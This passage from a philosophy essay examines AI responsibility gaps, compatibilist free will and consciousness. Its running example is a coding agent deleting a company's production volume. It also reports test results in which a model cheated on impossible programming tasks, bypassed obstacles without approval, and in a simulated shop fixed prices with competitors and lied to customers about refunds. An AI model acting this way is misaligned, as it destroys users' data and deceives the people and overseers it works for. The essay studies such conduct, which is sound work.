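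Other philosophers accept that gaps arise but think people can close them. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed an exchange in which someone who accepts a prestigious post also agrees to bear responsibility for what an autonomous system does. A commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm her weapons cause. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it. If a girl offers to take the blame for a window her brother broke, she doesn't deserve it even if her parents accept her offer.

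In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) rejects their proposal and defends a more modest one. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused, before or after it happens, by saying so, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. If a surgeon tells a patient, "I will answer for what this tool did to you," the patient can demand an explanation from her that he perhaps could not have demanded before. Kiener grants Matthias's premises for the sake of argument and denies only that the gap has to stay open. The objection about the window does not apply to his proposal, because people can choose to take on a duty to answer, though they cannot choose to take on guilt. But the proposal depends on volunteers, and a bank could press its loan officers to volunteer for decisions they had no power to change.

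Other critics accept the gap but question whether it is cause for alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur, and argued that gaps would be little cause for concern even if they did. Gogoshin reports that Königs answered Danaher by pointing out that courts can justify sanctions by their future effects, such as deterrence, and that this may satisfy the public's desire for justice.

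Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible and that responsibility gaps therefore arise, but she denies that AI created the problem or that the gaps threaten anything worth protecting. In her view, blame often does harm instead of serving its supposed aims of discouraging wrongdoing and making people more sensitive to moral reasons, and other methods can achieve those aims. She would rather examine how people make moral decisions and the people and interests behind AI.

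Lauwaert and Oimann support part of this by arguing that two purposes blame might serve could be met in other ways. The first is to prevent further harm. If hiring software ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to stop it from doing so again, and punishing someone would add nothing to the repair. The second is to affirm the victim's worth. They argue that a community can do this without blaming anyone, for example by holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

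The point about prevention is persuasive where someone has a reason to make the repair, but a company's reason may be the prospect of blame or liability. The funeral is a weaker answer to Sparrow, who thought the families of the dead were also entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why it happened, which they cannot learn from a funeral.

Danaher himself later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that gaps can be welcome when every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty whichever patient she treats. If a machine made the choice, she might be spared some of that burden. This is a benefit only if the machine chooses at least as well as she would. The argument also doesn't apply to cases like Tom's, where a better-designed robot would have hurt nobody.

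### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The replies so far contain no objection to the claim that AI behaviour is unpredictable. In one respect, though, present AI systems are easier to predict than Matthias's lifts. A language model's numerical settings normally stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use. Tests can show what kinds of failure occur and give some idea of how often, but they cannot show what an agent will do on a particular occasion, because that depends on the task and on the files and tools it finds.

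Before releasing Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic tested it on programming tasks designed to be impossible to complete properly. The model cheated on 50 per cent of them, and still cheated on 23 per cent when told to report the problem instead. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic designed a test that closely resembles the PocketOS case. The model is partway through a difficult task on a simulated production system, with little time, nobody to ask, and a tempting option that is destructive and unauthorised. Mythos Preview took that option 0.3 per cent of the time, a significant improvement on every earlier model in the test.

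At that rate, a million equally tempting situations would produce about 3,000 destructive actions. Ordinary work is rarely so tempting, and another AI model simulated the results of the commands, so this figure is not a forecast. But customers have reason to expect some destructive actions, and Anthropic still reported occasional ones in tests of the more recent Mythos 5. In the news report *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described another that destroyed a year of lecture notes.

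People can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the act that causes it. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that this can be enough for responsibility. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure or know when one would come, but he knew that one might and drove anyway. They think the same holds for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person who uses a self-driving car, since both know what kinds of accident can happen. Their view contradicts Matthias's second premise, because it implies that people can be responsible for events they could not control once under way. They accept that there may still be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

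Their argument shows that foreseeing a kind of harm can satisfy the knowledge condition, but blame requires more. Every driver knows that cars sometimes injure cyclists. If a careful driver hits a cyclist who swerves in front of her, we don't blame her, even though she could foresee that kind of harm. The driver with epilepsy is different because his risk was much higher and he could have taken the bus. People who foresee a kind of harm deserve blame for it if they lacked a good enough reason to run the risk or failed to take reasonable precautions.

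For someone to be blamed, the kind of harm should also be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Everyone knows that software sometimes fails, but no one can tell from that which precaution to take. A warning that a model uses login tokens it happens to find is more useful, because a customer can keep tokens out of its reach.

This also answers Matthias's objection to statistics. A pharmacist who learns that one bottle in a thousand has the wrong label can't tell which one it is, but she has good reason to check them all. If she doesn't and a mislabelled bottle poisons a patient, she can't defend herself by saying that she couldn't tell from the statistic whether that bottle was mislabelled.

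By this standard, the PocketOS deletion did not leave a responsibility gap. The kind of harm was familiar, even though nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete that volume on that afternoon. According to Crane, a Cursor agent had deleted files in December 2025 after its user told it not to run anything, and a member of Cursor's team had publicly acknowledged a critical bug. The day before the PocketOS deletion, Railway was promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform. When its chief executive, Jake Cooper, heard about the deletion, he replied that it shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, so Railway had apparently considered the danger, even if its tests missed this case. Anthropic had published its warning about tokens. On Sparrow's reasoning, that moves some responsibility to the companies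 that used the model anyway, provided they could be expected to read the warning. PocketOS had less reason than its suppliers to follow such reports, but it should have known that an agent with access to its files might misuse a credential. Since the missing precautions would have been easy to take, foreseeing the kind of harm was enough for blame.

Responsibility gaps are more likely when a kind of misbehaviour is new. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, mainly to measure its abilities. Anthropic reported that the model agreed on prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds, and it advised developers to take more care with instructions to maximise a single measure of success. A shopkeeper who had given the model such instructions before anyone knew of this behaviour would have a better excuse than one who did so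 afterwards. Even the first shopkeeper's excuse would be imperfect if he had told the model, as Andon Labs did, to do what it takes to maximise profits.

A gap can also remain when everyone knows the risk and takes every reasonable precaution. We would usually call the result an accident, as with the vehicle on Mars, but this is harder when the agent does something that would be wrong if a person did it. Suppose a care agency asks a well-tested AI agent to check a client's address. To confirm it, the agent opens her private letters and sends copies to her estranged son. She could rightly resent a human assistant who did this. But if the agency and the developer were as careful as anyone could ask, she cannot rightly resent them, so her resentment has no proper target unless the agent could be one.

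## The view that AI can meet compatibilist tests of free agency

The client could fairly resent the agent that copied her letters only if it acted freely enough to deserve blame. Compatibilists judge this by whether an agent has certain abilities, though they disagree about which ones. They reject the common argument that a computer can't act freely because it follows fixed rules.

### Four compatibilist tests

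In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also want not to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he wanted to resist. The other takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, and thought that animals and very young children are wantons too.

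An AI agent can write that it would rather not cut corners, but to pass Frankfurt's test this preference would have to influence what it does. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a similar ability, that of representing one's reasons as reasons, reflecting on them, and approving or rejecting them as a result. An experimenter could look for this ability by asking a coding model whether it wants to act on the goal of passing the tests by any means, then giving it a chance to cheat. If it answers no and then cheats as often as it did before being asked, it might resemble the addict who struggles and loses, but the simpler explanation is that its answer did not affect what it did.

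In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the process that leads to an act, such as deliberation or a reflex, the mechanism. In their view, a person is responsible for an act only if the mechanism is the person's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. To be moderately reasons-responsive, the mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A gambler who would leave the table to answer his phone but not to escape a fire does not meet this requirement. In at least one possible situation, the mechanism must also act on a good enough reason to do otherwise.

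Present AI agents plausibly react to reasons to that limited extent. Opus 4.6 cheated on impossible programming tasks less than half as often when Anthropic told it to report those tasks instead. The remaining cheating doesn't disqualify the model, because people also sometimes ignore reasons they recognise.

It is harder to show that a model recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas, then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The models adjusted their choices, which Morgan Porter counts as evidence of reasons-responsiveness. But social pressure is usually a poor reason to change a moral judgement, so a model that gives way to it may just be suggestible. A better experiment would vary relevant and irrelevant considerations separately and check that only the relevant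 ones change the answer.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza thought that people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. People do this by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for it, and basing both beliefs on evidence. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a lasting view of oneself that is already in place when one acts. The PocketOS agent's statement that it had broken its rules sounds like taking responsibility, but the agent made it afterwards because Crane asked, and a different question might have drawn a different answer.

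Susan Wolf thought that even a person who fully endorses his own values might not be responsible. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), she imagined JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later sends people to be tortured on a whim. JoJo has no wish to be different, but Wolf doubted that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She therefore argued that responsibility also requires sanity, which she defined as the ability to understand the world accurately, including the difference between right and wrong.

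A language model asked whether it may delete a stranger's records will normally answer that it may not, so it has the information that JoJo lacks. It is uncertain whether that information affects the model's behaviour when it is halfway through a task and nobody has raised the subject.

Daniel Dennett's test is the easiest for an AI agent to pass. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict richly and reliably in this way really is an intentional system. Programmers already treat coding agents like this. If an agent "wants" the tests to pass and "believes"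 that a missing file is making them fail, they expect it to look for the file.

### List's three conditions

Dennett's stance is a test of agency, not yet of free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on it by proposing three conditions that are individually necessary and together sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
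2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Unlike Dennett, List treats a successful explanation as evidence of an ability, not as what the ability consists in. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. Similarly, if we need beliefs and goals to explain an AI system's behaviour, we have reason to think it has them.

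List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how they should be. One objection is that language models may have no stable beliefs, since they can give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies that a system trained only to predict text could still develop internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track places and dates. This finding supports the claim that models represent facts, but it isn't evidence that they have stable goals.

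List argues that the second condition follows from explaining behaviour in terms of goals. Such an explanation assumes that the agent had several options, evaluated them in some way and took one. When investigators ask why a self-driving car went through a junction, they want to know why it did that instead of stopping, so they assume it could have stopped.

Frankfurt denied that responsibility requires alternatives. As List recounts in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, whose brain implant will make him do something if he doesn't choose to do it himself. Jones does choose it, so the implant never activates. He seems responsible even though he could not have avoided the act. List answers that Jones still had alternatives in his own mind, because he could have made the choice or left it to the implant. Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who reportedly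 said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. In List's reading, Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to betray his values.

Causal control requires what List calls a difference-making cause. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an act if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the act.
2. If the agent had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would still perform the act.

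Suppose a woman leaves a party because she intends to catch the last train. She would have stayed without that intention, but given the intention, she would have left even if it had been raining or the music had been better. Her intention therefore passes both tests, while the exact state of her neurons fails the first, because she would still have left if their activity had been slightly different, as long as she had the same intention.

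The same reasoning applies to software. An agent that aims to repair a broken link would leave the page alone if it did not have that aim, and would repair the link even if the user phrased the request differently. The numbers inside the model change with every phrasing, so the aim explains the repair better than any particular set of numbers. List would say that such an agent controls what it does.

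### How fixed rules can leave more than one option

List's second condition seems to conflict with the way computers work. Morgan Porter, for instance, set the models' "temperature", which controls randomness in their output, to zero, so that the same input should always produce the same output. It is not obvious how such a system could have done anything else.

Some compatibilists, among them G. E. Moore, argued that a person could have done otherwise if they would have done otherwise had they chosen to. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) finds this condition too weak. A man with a deep obsession may be unable even to try anything else, although he would succeed if he tried. List wants the alternative to be really possible, and he argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system.

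A small example shows how this works. Imagine an agent with six micro-states, which are complete descriptions of everything happening inside the machine and its surroundings. A fixed rule gives at most one successor for each. Someone who describes the agent in ordinary terms groups the six into four coarser states:

| Micro-state | Next micro-state | Coarser state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Finds a token |
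| 2 | 4 | Finds a token |
| 3 | 5 | Considers what to do |
| 4 | 6 | Considers what to do |
| 5 | End | Uses the token |
| 6 | End | Asks the user |

If the agent starts in state 1, it must go through state 3 to state 5. If it starts in state 2, it must go through state 4 to state 6. Nothing is left open for someone who knows the micro-state. But in the coarser description, both runs begin the same way. The agent finds a token and considers what to do, and it can then either use the token or ask the user.

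In List's formal definition, a system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that are identical up to some time are identical for ever. The micro-histories (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6) differ from the first step, so they satisfy this definition. The coarser histories are identical for two steps and then differ, so they violate it. A system can therefore be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, even though its micro-state always fixes its coarser state.

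The usual objection is that the second possibility is only a product of ignorance. Jesús Zamora compared it to weather forecasting in a comment on *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List's post for general readers on The Brains Blog. Temperatures and wind speeds may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but Zamora took this to show only that they describe the atmosphere incompletely. In the post, List replies to objections of this kind that indeterminism at the coarser level means only that the coarser state doesn't settle what comes next, and that adding the micro-state changes the subject to another level. He also thinks that human action belongs at the coarser level, because our best explanations of it are at that level.

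In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to dispute List's view. He argues that, on assumptions List accepts, physical determinism would prevent the agent from doing otherwise.

Even if List is right, his second condition is not very demanding. The weather also has more than one possible future when we describe it coarsely, but List would agree that a storm lacks free will, since it has no goals or intentions. So the first and third conditions mostly determine which systems have free will. Adding randomness to a model's output wouldn't help it meet List's conditions, because he distinguishes having options from acting at random.

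### Why chess programs and thermostats do not qualify

A chess program also seems to choose when it compares the legal moves and plays the one that scores best, and a thermostat seems to "want" a room at 20 degrees. Dung says that a chess program has goals in a minimal sense, because attributing goals to it helps people predict its moves. List sets a higher standard for free will, under which treating the system as an agent that makes choices must be clearly better than explaining it in other terms.

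Chess programs and thermostats do not meet this standard. One can describe a chess program as a rule that assigns a next position to every board position, and a thermostat as a switch that responds to temperature. These descriptions explain the behaviour as well as beliefs and wants would, and are arguably simpler. But we have no practical way to explain what people do without referring to what they believe and want. List thinks the same could be true of an AI system too complex to explain feasibly in other ways.

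The line is less clear than these examples suggest. The chess program AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, learned by playing against itself and developed a complex way of evaluating positions that nobody had written. In principle, one can still describe it as a rule from positions to moves, but one can also describe a language model as a rule from text to the next piece of text. The difference between them has to lie in how useful each description is in practice. Researchers may one day find a manageable explanation of what happens inside language models, which would weaken the case for attributing free will to them. On List's account, people would then have less evidence that the models ever had free will, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

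### Martela's claim that current agents already have free will

List sets out criteria but does not try to settle whether any existing system meets them. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), the philosopher Frank Martela goes further, arguing that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". An agent has this if we need to attribute free will to it in order to understand and predict what it does. Martela contrasts it with physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that AI agents have physical free will or that they are conscious.

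Martela's two examples are Voyager, a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft with the help of a language model, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and revises the plans when something goes wrong. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what either does is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that the result applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

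List shares most of this reasoning but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will. He thinks that free will is not a physical property, and that the distinction wrongly makes the functional kind look inferior.

Voyager supports Martela's claim better than Spitenik does, because Spitenik is a fictional drone that illustrates the criteria without being evidence about real machines. Voyager's numerical settings alone would not explain why it went looking for iron. But Voyager had less freedom than the phrase "sets itself goals" suggests, since its designers gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible and it chose only the steps.

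Martela's word "only" is also too strong. When an agent fails, engineers often attribute the failure to a misleading instruction, a missing file or a habit that training produced. Such explanations fall between those that cite numerical settings and those that cite beliefs, and they sometimes predict the next failure better than any goal does. Whether the intentional explanation is the best one depends partly on how consistently the agent pursues its apparent goals.

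### Whether models have stable values

Consistency matters to List's account because of the second counterfactual. If a commitment to honest work explains why an agent did not cheat, the agent should also not cheat in similar circumstances. If a small change of setting makes it cheat, the commitment either did not make the difference or was not the commitment it appeared to be.

List regards it as largely an empirical question whether AI systems have stable states of this kind. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 offer some evidence. The model had become more careful about destructive steps in coding work, but it often worked around obstacles without approval when operating software through a graphical interface. If respect for the user's permission restrained it, the interface should have made little difference. The model may have learned caution only in coding.

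That comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of tests did not measure exactly the same behaviour. A fairer experiment would present the model with the same temptation in both settings and compare its behaviour.

Opus 4.6's behaviour in the simulated vending-machine business is harder to reconcile with a settled value, because it lied to customers about their refunds. A model committed to honesty would have told them the truth, even though Andon Labs wanted it to do what it takes to maximise profits.

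The model went on cheating on some of the impossible programming tasks after Anthropic had told it to report them. So it did not consistently pursue the goal of following its instructions either, which a defender of Martela could propose as its stable goal.

This doesn't make the model unfree. People's honesty also varies with their surroundings, and we still blame an accountant who starts falsifying expenses because everyone else in the office does. But the accountant usually keeps some values that his colleagues can't easily change, and he can often say afterwards that he acted against them. The tests make it doubtful that honesty was a settled value for Opus 4.6. They are weaker evidence against the model having goals during a single task, which is all List's first condition requires.

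### Goals from outside and actions on request

A more sweeping objection is that AI systems have no goals of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that AI systems lack even basic agency. A bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive, whereas an AI system, in their view, pursues goals in a way that is more apparent than real, because it optimises outcomes that others specified in advance, within limits set by its programming and training data.

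They think AI is further still from full autonomy, which requires the agent to set and revise its own goals, choose among a worthwhile range of options and reflect critically on its values. Those values must also be authentically its own. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who can decide when to drink his water but hardly directs his own life. They add that current AI systems resemble people raised under severe oppression, because others have imposed values on them that they cannot critically revise.

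Part of this argument is out of date. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as static and unable to adapt to new contexts, but a present agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. "Pre-programmed objectives" is also a poor description of what happened at PocketOS, since nobody gave the agent the goal of deleting a volume. The argument about autonomy is stronger. An agent that changes its method ten times in an hour may never question its end goal, which still usually comes from a person. The design argument concerns whether values that came from someone else can ever be an agent's own.

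Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. Nyholm relied on this when he described machines as collaborators in projects that people initiate, and Dung notes that animals, unlike a chatbot, start acting without being prompted. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it is inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for months and responds flexibly to threats that nobody listed in advance. It would be odd to say that the drone takes no initiative just because someone once switched it on.

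List's reply is effective against the objection about prompts. A plumber comes only when someone calls, but she decides how to repair the pipe and is responsible for the repair. Similarly, a person had to start the PocketOS agent, but nobody had to suggest the deletion to it. The reply is less effective against Formosa and colleagues, because the plumber can also refuse the job, raise her prices or give up plumbing, while the agent had no comparable life in which its task was one option among others.

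### What moral agency adds to free will

Even if a present AI agent met List's three conditions, that would not be enough to make it blameworthy. List holds that free will is necessary for responsibility, because we would not hold something responsible if it could not make choices or control what it did. But he thinks it is not sufficient, and gives other primates as an example. A chimpanzee pursues goals, faces options and acts on its intentions, so it probably has free will in his sense. But we don't hold it morally responsible for taking another's food, because it lacks the human capacity to think about what one ought to do.

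Moral agency adds that capacity, together with the ability to act on it. Formosa and colleagues illustrate the difference with toasters. One toaster has a light that warns people when it is too hot to touch, because its designers wanted to prevent burns. An imaginary second toaster turns on the light because it has worked out that it should warn people. Only the second does anything like moral deliberation, and even it would not be a moral agent if it could handle no other moral question. Formosa and colleagues think a future system might qualify as a limited moral agent if it could identify and weigh moral considerations across a wide variety of new situations. They leave open whether it would need to be conscious, while List says that free will, at least, does not require consciousness.

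A language model can already do some of this in words. It can identify the moral considerations in an unfamiliar story and say which matter most, which no chimpanzee can do. But an agent also has to act on those considerations, and the lies about refunds suggest that a model can follow its instructions over what it would say about honesty if asked. Martela concludes from the same gap that the more freedom people give AI, the more it needs a moral compass from the start, so developers should know enough moral philosophy to provide one. He suggests that responsibility may move from developers to the AI itself, but in the same statement he more cautiously calls free will "one step closer" to AI having responsibility.

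### Companies as a comparison

List would point to companies to show that something without a brain could have free will. He and Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, and *Do group agents have free will?* applies the three conditions to them. The argument depends on showing that a company can hold a view that none of its members holds.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to install a safety device. They agree to install it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it.

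| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Affordable? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the device, each for a different reason. But if the board votes on the three questions separately and follows the results, the company will install it. The company's decision comes from a procedure that combines the directors' judgements, and is not a summary of what they individually want.

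List argues that such a company can meet all three conditions. Economists explain its behaviour by attributing goals to it, and it faces real options, such as whether to enter a new market. It also has causal control, because its intention makes the difference to what it does. If one director had voted differently on a question that had a large enough majority anyway, the company would have had the same intention and acted the same way. Kendy Hess, who defended free will in companies before List did, replied to the worry that they are only puppets of outside forces by arguing that they act from their own motives and respond to reasons through their own procedures.

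In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List treats AI systems as artificial agents like companies, but built from electronic parts instead of people. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. The comparison defeats the assumption that only a living body can make choices. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can be moral agents, because a company has people inside it who already understand moral reasons. A director can object that a plan would cheat pensioners, and the board's procedure can turn her objection into company policy. An AI system has to recognise that objection by itself or rely on someone outside it.

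List writes that when a company does wrong, some individuals within it may be blameworthy too. By the same reasoning, blaming an AI system would not excuse the people who built or used it.

### The PocketOS agent by these standards

The PocketOS agent passes Dennett's test fairly easily. The most natural explanation of the deletion is that the agent wanted to fix a credential mismatch and believed that deleting a volume would do so and would affect only the staging environment. On List's account, it also had alternatives, since it could have reported the mismatch or asked someone about the token. If it had not been trying to fix the mismatch, it would presumably have left the volume alone.

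The second counterfactual is more doubtful. The model is usually cautious about destructive commands, so the same goal would probably not have led it to delete anything in many similar situations. The goal of fixing the mismatch was therefore not enough to make the difference. A specific intention to delete the volume might have been, but the main evidence that the agent had one is an explanation it produced afterwards. Anthropic or Anysphere could investigate by rerunning the task many times with small changes, which is not possible with a human suspect.

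Those runs could also test for moral agency. In some, the volume could be empty, and in others it could hold the bookings of people due to collect a car on Saturday morning, with a note in the files saying so. An agent that avoided deletion equally in both cases might only have learned to be wary of a type of command. If it was more careful when people would be stranded, even when the note was reworded and the instructions stressed speed, that would be some evidence that it could recognise a moral reason and act on it. On List's account, without such evidence, the agent may still have deleted the data freely, but Crane has no more reason to resent it than he would have to resent a chimpanzee that pulled out the server's plug.

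## The view that only a conscious being can be responsible

Suppose Anthropic reran the PocketOS task many times and found that the agent took more care when people would be stranded. Some philosophers would still deny that Crane could fairly resent the agent, because in their view it feels nothing. They have several reasons, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

People who hold this view use "consciousness" to mean having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Sentience is the narrower capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A being that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain would be conscious without being sentient.

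### Understanding harm without feeling any

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) starts from a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people and behave like them but have no experiences. Véliz imagines zombies that give to charity and betray their friends much as we do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms are already a little like them.

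Véliz argues that a being acts for a moral reason only if it understands why the reason matters. To understand why hurting someone is bad, it has to know what pain is like. It also has to care, because Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. It might have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each, but none of them would matter to it.

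Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. The software cannot consider whether this is right. A current language model can explain what is wrong with such a campaign and may refuse to help with it. But a zombie could do the same, so this doesn't answer her main argument.

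Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being that had never felt pain could still know a great deal about it, just as we can think about other people's pain without feeling it. Such a being could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. That would be enough for it to work out its obligations. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler also points out that many desires involve no particular feeling. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing, so perhaps a being without feelings could care about other people in the sense of wanting them to be well.

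The octopus example is less damaging to Véliz than it looks, because she requires a moral agent to have felt only some pleasure and pain, not every kind of pain. She says that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Everyone who worries about octopuses meets her requirement. Semler accepts that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and that the argument is therefore partly speculative. But Semler asks why a small amount of experience should make so much difference when most of what we know about other people's suffering comes from other sources. Véliz answers that experience gives us a sense of what we can do to others. It is hard to say whether that sense is extra knowledge or only a vivid way of having the same knowledge.

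Véliz argues that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, citing psychopaths, who can report what other people think is wrong but feel no remorse. Semler replies that they may simply be bad moral agents. If they are not moral agents at all, the reason could be that they govern themselves poorly rather than that they lack sympathy. Psychopaths can also feel pain, so they show at most that a moral agent needs moral emotions. Véliz's further claim that these emotions depend on sentience needs a separate defence.

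Semler's reply concerns responsibility as well as good behaviour. A zombie might injure someone, know that this was wrong, explain why and offer to pay. Semler sees no reason to excuse it merely because it does not know what an injury feels like. If that is right, the act is attributable to the zombie and the zombie is answerable for it. It is less clear whether resentment or punishment would also be appropriate, and Semler accepts that some responses, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, would be out of place.

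### Whether moral agency presupposes consciousness

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

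List disputes the first part. He thinks that even a zombie could meet his three conditions for free will, and that a being that only watched and never chose could have experiences without free will. But he does not think free will is enough for responsibility, so his reply leaves open whether a being without consciousness could know right from wrong or be a sensible target of censure.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends a "mind-less morality". For Floridi and Sanders, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on how much detail we use to describe it. A moral agent is one whose actions can do good or evil. We set a threshold for acceptable behaviour, and the agent is good if it always stays within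 the threshold and evil if it ever violates it.

Floridi and Sanders show how people can assess and correct a machine without first deciding whether it has a mind. This would work well for software that controls a hospital drug pump. The hospital could set a maximum dose, check whether the software ever exceeds it, and withdraw the software if it does, without having to think that the software deserved blame. On Floridi and Sanders's account, a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility, and animals and organisations count as moral agents. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone whom we can praise or blame. Philosophers usually use the term that way, and in that sense Floridi and Sanders have not shown that an unconscious machine could be a moral agent.

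*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. This bears on responsibility because Gudmunsen holds that moral agents must generally be responsible for what they do. Gudmunsen argues that people are good at telling who is a moral agent, even though they don't know who is conscious. One objection is that we do know that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish.

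Another objection is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. People could recognise gold long before anyone knew about its atoms, but nothing without those atoms is gold. Similarly, people might recognise moral agents by what they say and do, even though only conscious beings qualify. Limiting the argument to non-humans doesn't seem to remove this difficulty, and it adds another, because we have had little practice at recognising non-human moral agents and don't know how good we are at it. Gudmunsen thinks that no artificial agent qualifies yet, because none is both autonomous and sufficiently responsive to moral reasons.

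### Whether a machine could be punished

Someone could accept that an unconscious machine understands right and wrong and still doubt that it could be responsible, because of what is supposed to follow from responsibility. Sparrow argued as follows:

1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. Treatment counts as punishment only if the offender suffers from it.
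3. The suffering must be of a kind that we find morally compelling, as we do with human suffering.
4. No machine can suffer in this way for the foreseeable future.
5. Therefore no machine can be morally responsible for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow considered several ways to punish a military robot. The army could dock its wages, if it earned any, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But a victim's grieving relative would not accept that a robot had suffered because its gears went unoiled or because it could not play chess online. Sparrow's test was whether, if we punished the robot and then found that another machine had dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something. If so, the robot would be a moral person, and an army would have to worry about its death as it does about a soldier's. The army would then have much less reason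 to send it to war in place of people.

The philosopher Zac Cogley rejects the second step, or at least its importance, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. He considers future robots that can tell soldiers from civilians and decide for themselves whether to attack. Because they would sometimes make mistakes, their designers would have to give them a way to learn from criticism. Cogley calls this "machine guilt". It is an internal state, not necessarily a painful one, that registers that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then changes how the robot judges similar acts.

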